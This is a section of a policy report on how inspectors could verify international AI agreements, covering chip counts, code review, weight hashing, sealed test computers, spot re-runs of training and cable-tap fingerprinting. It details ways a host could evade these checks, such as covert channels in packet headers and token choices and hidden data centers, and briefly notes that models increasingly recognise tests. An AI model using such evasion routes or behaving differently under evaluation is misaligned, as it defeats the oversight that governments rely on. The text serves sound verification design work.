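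## What inspectors would learn from data centers, training code and weights

No public agreement gives foreign inspectors the right to enter an AI data center, so the evidence on what they would learn comes from engineering proposals and a few experiments. How much they would need to see depends on the rule. Inspectors checking a limit on the size of training runs would have to count chips and the hours they run. Inspectors checking that a developer tested a model before releasing it would need some access to the model, and those enforcing a ban on certain research would probably have to read code.

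| | Data center | Training code | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compliance question** | How many chips are there, and what are they running? | Did the developer use a forbidden method? | Is this the declared model, and what can it do? |
| **What else a visitor could learn** | Total computing power, weak points, other customers' work | Methods that competitors lack | Everything, if the visitor can copy them |
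| **Likely objectors** | Host state, cloud customers, chip makers | Developer | Developer and host state |
| **Proposed limits on access** | Cameras, network taps, separate sites | Review on the premises, automated review | Fingerprints, tests inside sealed computers |

The row on objectors is partly inference, since nobody has yet put a formal request to most of these parties.

### Counting chips

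*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install security cameras to detect any removal of chips. This takes no new technology. Inspectors can then compare the hours the chips could have run with the hours used by the jobs the owner declared. A hypothetical data center with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month (10,000 chips × 720 hours). If inspectors can confirm that declared jobs used 6.9 million, 300,000 are unaccounted for. A forbidden training run that needs 3 million chip-hours could not have fit into that month's remainder, but it could have been spread over ten such months or ten such data centers.

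A chip count also measures a country's strength in AI, and China's would probably reveal more than the United States'. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owns them. For another 1.1 million, Epoch could identify only the country, China. Inspectors in Chinese data centers could see how many chips are American models that export rules should have kept out and how many are Chinese, and Beijing has reason to hide both figures. The equal overflights proposed in 1955 would have favored the Americans in the same way.

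A visitor can also see where the power comes in, how the cooling works and which switches connect the halls, all of which someone planning sabotage would want to know. The cabling layout is commercially valuable too, because the way a developer connects thousands of chips affects how much time they sit idle.

A cloud company could be training a large model in one hall of a building, running a bank's software in the next and working for a defence ministry in a third. The bank would object to inspection because a contract, and often a privacy law, protects its data, rather than on grounds of sovereignty. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that cloud companies already record chip-hours, networking and power use for billing, so inspectors could learn a good deal without opening customers' files. But those records still show how much each customer rents, which a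 competitor or an intelligence service would like to know.

One remedy is to put the AI work covered by an agreement in separate buildings, so that inspectors have no reason to enter the others. This would be expensive for cloud companies, which earn money by reassigning chips from one customer to another. It also does little to protect secrets in military AI, because a treaty must either open military sites to the other side's inspectors or exempt them, and a state that wants to cheat will use exempt sites.

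Instruments inside a monitored site can replace some inspection visits. Scher and Thiergart favour a cap on the data that can pass between groups of chips. In their example, a group of 128 chips exchanges data quickly internally, but its link to the outside is only fast enough for a model's text answers and too slow for efficient training across many groups. In a large training run, the groups must repeatedly share their updates to the model. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, one exchange is 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days over a link that carries one megabyte a second. Enforcing the cap doesn't require reading any code. But Ansari cites research that cut the bandwidth needed for distributed training a hundredfold, which would shorten the exchange to about 33 minutes and make the cap less effective.

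Sensors can also help identify what the chips are doing. Ansari reports that software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from readings such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested how well this works when the owner disguises the job.

Chip makers have the most to lose when the monitoring device is inside the chip. One unsolved problem Baker and colleagues list is how to confirm that a chip's scanned layout matches its design files. For that check, a company like Nvidia might have to show the files to inspectors, some of whom might come from a country with its own chip industry. It would also have to sell the chips to customers who know the chips are used to monitor them. Devices attached outside the chip largely spare the maker both problems.

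### Code that a reader can remember

An inspector who reads training code may be able to memorize its most valuable part. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that algorithmic secrets are hard to secure because they are often small pieces of knowledge. A rival may also need little equipment to test them. Scher cites a finding that developers made around half of the innovations in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using less computing power than eight H100s provide (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip from 2022). Suppose that changing a few lines of code cuts the cost of a $500 million training run by a fifth. A competitor planning a similar run would save $100 million if an inspector passed on those lines.

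Scher considers the most demanding rule, an international halt to work on AI far more capable than humans, including research that could lead to it. He lists 28 mechanisms, of which eight are for covert projects, twelve are for organisations that have declared themselves, and five are for checking how known chips are used. The last three aim to prevent the development or spread of dangerous models and methods. Several mechanisms apply directly to code. Auditors could work full-time inside a company, staff could work in secured rooms without personal devices, and the company could keep a cryptographically signed record of its code for later audit.

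As a precedent for resident auditors, Scher cites the inspectors whom the US nuclear regulator has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But these inspectors work for a US agency, so the plants' owners need not fear that they will report to a foreign competitor.

A treaty could require foreign reviewers to have security clearance, read the code on the company's premises and leave their notes there. The host could reject individual reviewers, as it can under the nuclear and chemical treaties. Reviewers would still remember what the code contained. The treaty could also bar them from jobs in AI for some years, but the people best able to judge the code are the ones AI companies most want to hire, so few of them might agree to become reviewers.

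Scher also suggests having an AI system screen all of a company's code and report only findings that bear on compliance. The host could erase the system's memory afterwards. Scher thinks it would be difficult for inspectors to be sure that the review takes place every time it should and that nobody can trick the system. The two sides would also have to agree on who supplies it. Even a finding that bears on compliance can leak information. If the system reports that a company's code contains a new training algorithm, which is one of Scher's examples, a rival learns where to look for one, though not the algorithm itself.

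### Weights and sealed computers

Weights need the strictest protection, since a one-terabyte model fits on a portable drive. Whoever copies them takes the developer's product and perhaps also its country's lead in AI, so the company and its government both have an interest in refusing inspectors access. This objection does not apply to models whose weights anyone can already download.

Inspectors can answer some questions about a model without a copy of its weights. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. If a single number in the file changes, the hash changes completely, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. Inspectors who hold the hash of a model that passed a safety test can later check whether the developer is running that same model. However, developers revise their models often, and a changed hash doesn't show whether the revision was trivial.

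Someone has to run a model to find out what it can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that runs only programs both sides have approved and hides its contents from the computer's owner. The developer loads the model, the inspectors load their tests, and only the results come out. The tests have to stay secret too, because a developer who saw the questions could train the model to pass. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argued in 2025 that outside evaluation has to protect both sides, which they call "mutual privacy".

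Even a test that leaked no secrets might not settle a dispute between governments. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state, and Scher notes that models are getting better at recognising tests. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) raise a more basic problem in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Arms inspectors measure physical quantities, such as the neutrons from a missile, against objective standards, but there is no comparable way to detect harmful AI behaviour before it happens. Two governments could therefore run the same test on the same weights and disagree about the result.

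### Re-running parts of a training run

Inspectors may also want to know how a developer made a model, for instance whether it used the declared data and stayed within a size limit. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original. Several researchers have therefore proposed spot checks, which in outline work like this:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a complete snapshot of the model. The work between two checkpoints is a segment.
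2. The developer gives the inspectors the hash of each checkpoint as it is saved, along with hashes of the code and data, and keeps the files.
3. When the run is over, the inspectors choose segments at random.
4. For each segment, the developer loads the opening checkpoint, code and data into a machine that both sides trust. The machine confirms the hashes, repeats the training and compares the result with the closing checkpoint.
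5. The inspectors see a pass or a fail.

The developer has to hand over the hashes before it knows which segments the inspectors will choose, so it can't correct just those. If 5% of the segments are false, inspectors who repeat 50 at random have about a 92% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95^50). In a run of 10,000 segments, that means repeating only 0.5% of the training.

| Share of false segments | 50 checks | 300 checks | 3,200 checks |
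|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 39% | 95% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 96% |

Small violations are much harder to catch, and making 3,200 checks would mean repeating nearly a third of a run with 10,000 segments. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that a cheat who expects random checks will tamper with as few places as possible. Inspectors can respond by concentrating on the places where tampering would help the cheat most.

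A pass means only that the developer trained this model as declared. The inspectors still have to decide whether the declared data and code comply with the rule, and the developer may have trained another model somewhere else.

Jin and colleagues have built a system close to this scheme, called AFTUNE, for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model, which means training a finished model further on the customer's own data. The cloud company records hashes as it trains the model. A sealed environment later re-runs blocks that the customer chooses, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps. Recording added 11–28% to the training time for a language model with 14 billion weights, and 18–36% for one with 8 billion. Re-running one block of the larger model took between 30 seconds and two minutes.

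The results on cost are encouraging, but the models were far smaller than the leading ones. Jin and colleagues also assumed that the sealed environment was secure. A customer may accept that assumption about a cloud company's computer, but a government has much less reason to accept it about a rival's.

They also found that the final comparison can't require an exact match, because different chips round numbers differently and even an honest re-run gives a slightly different result. The machine therefore has to allow some tolerance. With one common number format, the tolerance needed to check a model's answers was wide enough for an attacker to exploit. A more precise format reduced the differences by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

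### Who builds the trusted machine

The weak point is the machine in step 4, which holds a real checkpoint. As with the information barrier for plutonium, the developer fears that the machine will leak secrets, and the inspectors fear that it is rigged to report a pass. Taking apart a spare machine would reassure both sides much less here, because an H100 chip has 80 billion transistors.

Sealed environments do not remove the difficulty, because their guarantees depend on secret keys inside the chip. According to Ansari, Nvidia fuses these keys into the H100 during manufacture. A Chinese inspector would therefore have to trust an American company subject to American law, and an American inspector would have the same problem with a Chinese chip. There is no obvious neutral supplier. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, but it is based in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory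 and the United States supplies with weapons.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would sit on every cable between a group of AI chips and the outside world and record hashes of everything that passed. It is meant to work without a processor that both sides trust. Each side would rely on some of the components and be able to watch the rest operate.

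The device first removes places where the host could hide a message. Each packet of data carries a header with some numbers that the sender can choose freely. A sender who picks 5001 rather than 5000 has sent one bit, and at 1,000 requests a second this adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. The device overwrites these numbers with random ones that the host and the inspectors generate together. Each side commits to a secret string of bits before seeing the other's, so neither can steer the result. Both then reveal their strings and combine them, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, 1011 from the host and 0110 from the inspectors give 1101.

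Next, the device holds the packets for a moment and releases them on a fixed schedule, since the host could otherwise signal by varying the gaps between them. It also calculates hashes of the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, along an optical fibre. A splitter, a passive component that diverts some of the light into a second fibre, gives the host a copy, so the host can confirm that nothing else is leaving. Other splitters let each side check the components it doesn't trust. Splitters run no software that either side could corrupt.

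Later, the inspectors pick hashes, and the host has to produce the records behind them and show that its declared work accounts for those records. The scheme still partly depends on a trusted machine, because a separate facility must re-run the work without revealing it to the inspectors. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that this facility could use ordinary, untrusted chips behind similar taps, which would stop the chips from leaking information about the work, but they leave the details to other research.

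### Leaks, tests and costs

The largest remaining leak in this scheme is through the AI model's own answers. Because of the rounding differences, a re-run can't always show whether the host tampered with the model's choice of the next token, a word or part of a word. A host could therefore hide about 0.1 bits in each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is answering users and the host controls all the answers. Exactly repeatable calculations would prevent most of this leakage, and Cankaya and colleagues say the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software for them. A host that faked hardware failures could leak only about 1,000 bits a day.

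Cloud customers may dislike the scheme more than the developer does, because the host has to keep the full contents of the traffic for as long as the agreement requires. For 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues put the upper limit at 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives to store that much would cost about €22.5 million, which is small compared with the cost of the data center. The drives would hold a year of other people's conversations, which hackers might try to steal and courts might order the host to hand over.

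The hashes can also reveal some of the data they cover. If a hash covers only one token and the rest of the message is predictable, inspectors can calculate the hash for each of the roughly 200,000 possible tokens and find the one that matches. Cankaya and colleagues recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing many packets together.

Nobody has built the whole device. Cankaya and colleagues ran a simulation at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than one typical data-center link. Other engineers have built parts of it that work at full speed, and Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could produce a demonstration in a few months. Even a working device could not directly detect forbidden work whose results never leave the building. Somebody would also have to watch the building for hidden cables and transmitters, so inspectors would see less but would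 still need access to the site.

Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace the trusted machine. A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof, the idea behind the neutron test for warheads, to show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the weights. But these proofs still take too long to be practical. Jin and colleagues, summarising earlier systems, report up to 15 minutes of extra computation for a single token from a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, an answer of 500 tokens would take more than five days. The one system they mention for training language models works only with a method that adjusts a small share of the weights. These figures are second-hand, and newer systems may be faster, but the reported proofs take thousands of times as long as running the model normally.

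### Readiness and hidden sites

Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate ways to catch a violation: security features in chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They are optimistic about the long run, and could outline a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified. But they expect states to be able to get around the first three, which are technical, until research has advanced substantially. The other three need less preparation, though their effectiveness is unclear.

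Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. If three independent checks each have a 50% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. In a closed state the checks may not be independent, because the same security service can guard the building, screen the staff and prepare them for interviews.

Most of the verification methods Scher and Thiergart describe require years of development, but they think governments could probably verify many agreements very soon if necessary, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the politics harder because inspectors would have to enter the buildings until the sealed devices are ready. Inspections would therefore be most intrusive in the first years of an agreement, when the parties trust each other least.

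Ansari is more doubtful, concluding from a rating of 20 hardware mechanisms that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. By one estimate in the paper, strong on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work began at the end of 2026, they would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari does rate on-site inspection as ready now.

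None of these methods works at a site that inspectors do not know about, and Scher calls secret data centers the most difficult challenge. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how small a site must be to escape detection. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100 the whole site fits into a 12-metre container. The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin. It comes from one test, in which software searching satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state that hides a site makes their work harder. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

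Such a site would be large enough to matter. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. If training uses 40% of that capacity, 10,000 chips take about 29 days to reach 10^25 operations, the point at which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. A site with 1,000 chips would take about 290 days. Training the largest current models takes far more computing, but developers need less each year to reach a given level of ability.

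Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight treaty proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, and so depend on visits that a government can refuse on grounds of sovereignty. Six include challenge inspections, which could reach a hidden site if somebody had reason to name it. Koopmanschap and Barten analyse only technical feasibility, but they acknowledge that objections over sovereignty and commercial interests may stop enforcement before technical limits do.

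### Who is likely to refuse what

The forecasts in this part are inferences from the earlier treaties, the conduct of governments and firms since 2023, and the technical proposals, not announced positions.

The US and Chinese governments will almost certainly refuse to let foreign inspectors copy the weights of their best private models, and the developers will support them. Hashes are the most likely early concession, since they take little effort to provide and reveal nothing about how good a model is. Supervised tests could follow, first on the developer's own computers. Although inspectors would have reason to distrust these, the developer would have even more reason to distrust computers owned by anyone else.

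Both governments will very probably keep foreign inspectors out of military data centers. Their secrecy objection would be sincere, because a visitor could learn about planning, targeting and intelligence work that no AI agreement covers. A first agreement would then apply only to civil sites, and each side would rely on its own intelligence to monitor military ones.

China will probably reject any chip that Americans can lock or track from abroad, and call it an infringement of sovereignty. Its summons to Nvidia in 2025 suggests this. Ansari expects other countries that import chips to resist remote shutdown for the same reason. A device outside the chip has a better chance of being accepted if Chinese engineers supply half of the parts. Beijing is also more likely to accept a check on the total computing power at declared sites than a list of chips by model, because the list would expose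 smuggling and the state of its own chip industry.

The United States will probably reject an international inspectorate and prefer reciprocal visits under a bilateral agreement. If China accepted such visits, Washington might well narrow its own proposal, as it did in August 1987 during the INF Treaty negotiations. AI companies would warn of Chinese industrial espionage, and constitutional limits on searching private premises would give the government a legal reason to narrow it.

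Developers will probably keep offering tests of outputs, documents and supervised access for evaluators from their own country. They will resist foreign reviewers of training code longer than they resist cameras in a data center, because they cannot take back what a reviewer has learned. Some may come to support inspection if it binds their competitors equally, as the large chemical companies did, but a company is less likely to do so while it believes it is ahead.

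Cloud companies will probably offer billing records instead of stored traffic, citing their customers' privacy, and their customers would mostly agree with them. Chip makers will oppose compulsory controls inside their products but tolerate external devices, which don't require them to reveal their designs and pose less risk to their foreign sales.

A serious accident could change some of these answers. Baker and colleagues cite the response to the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that a great enough threat can make even rivals cooperate quickly. But the test ban that followed in 1963 did not use inspectors.
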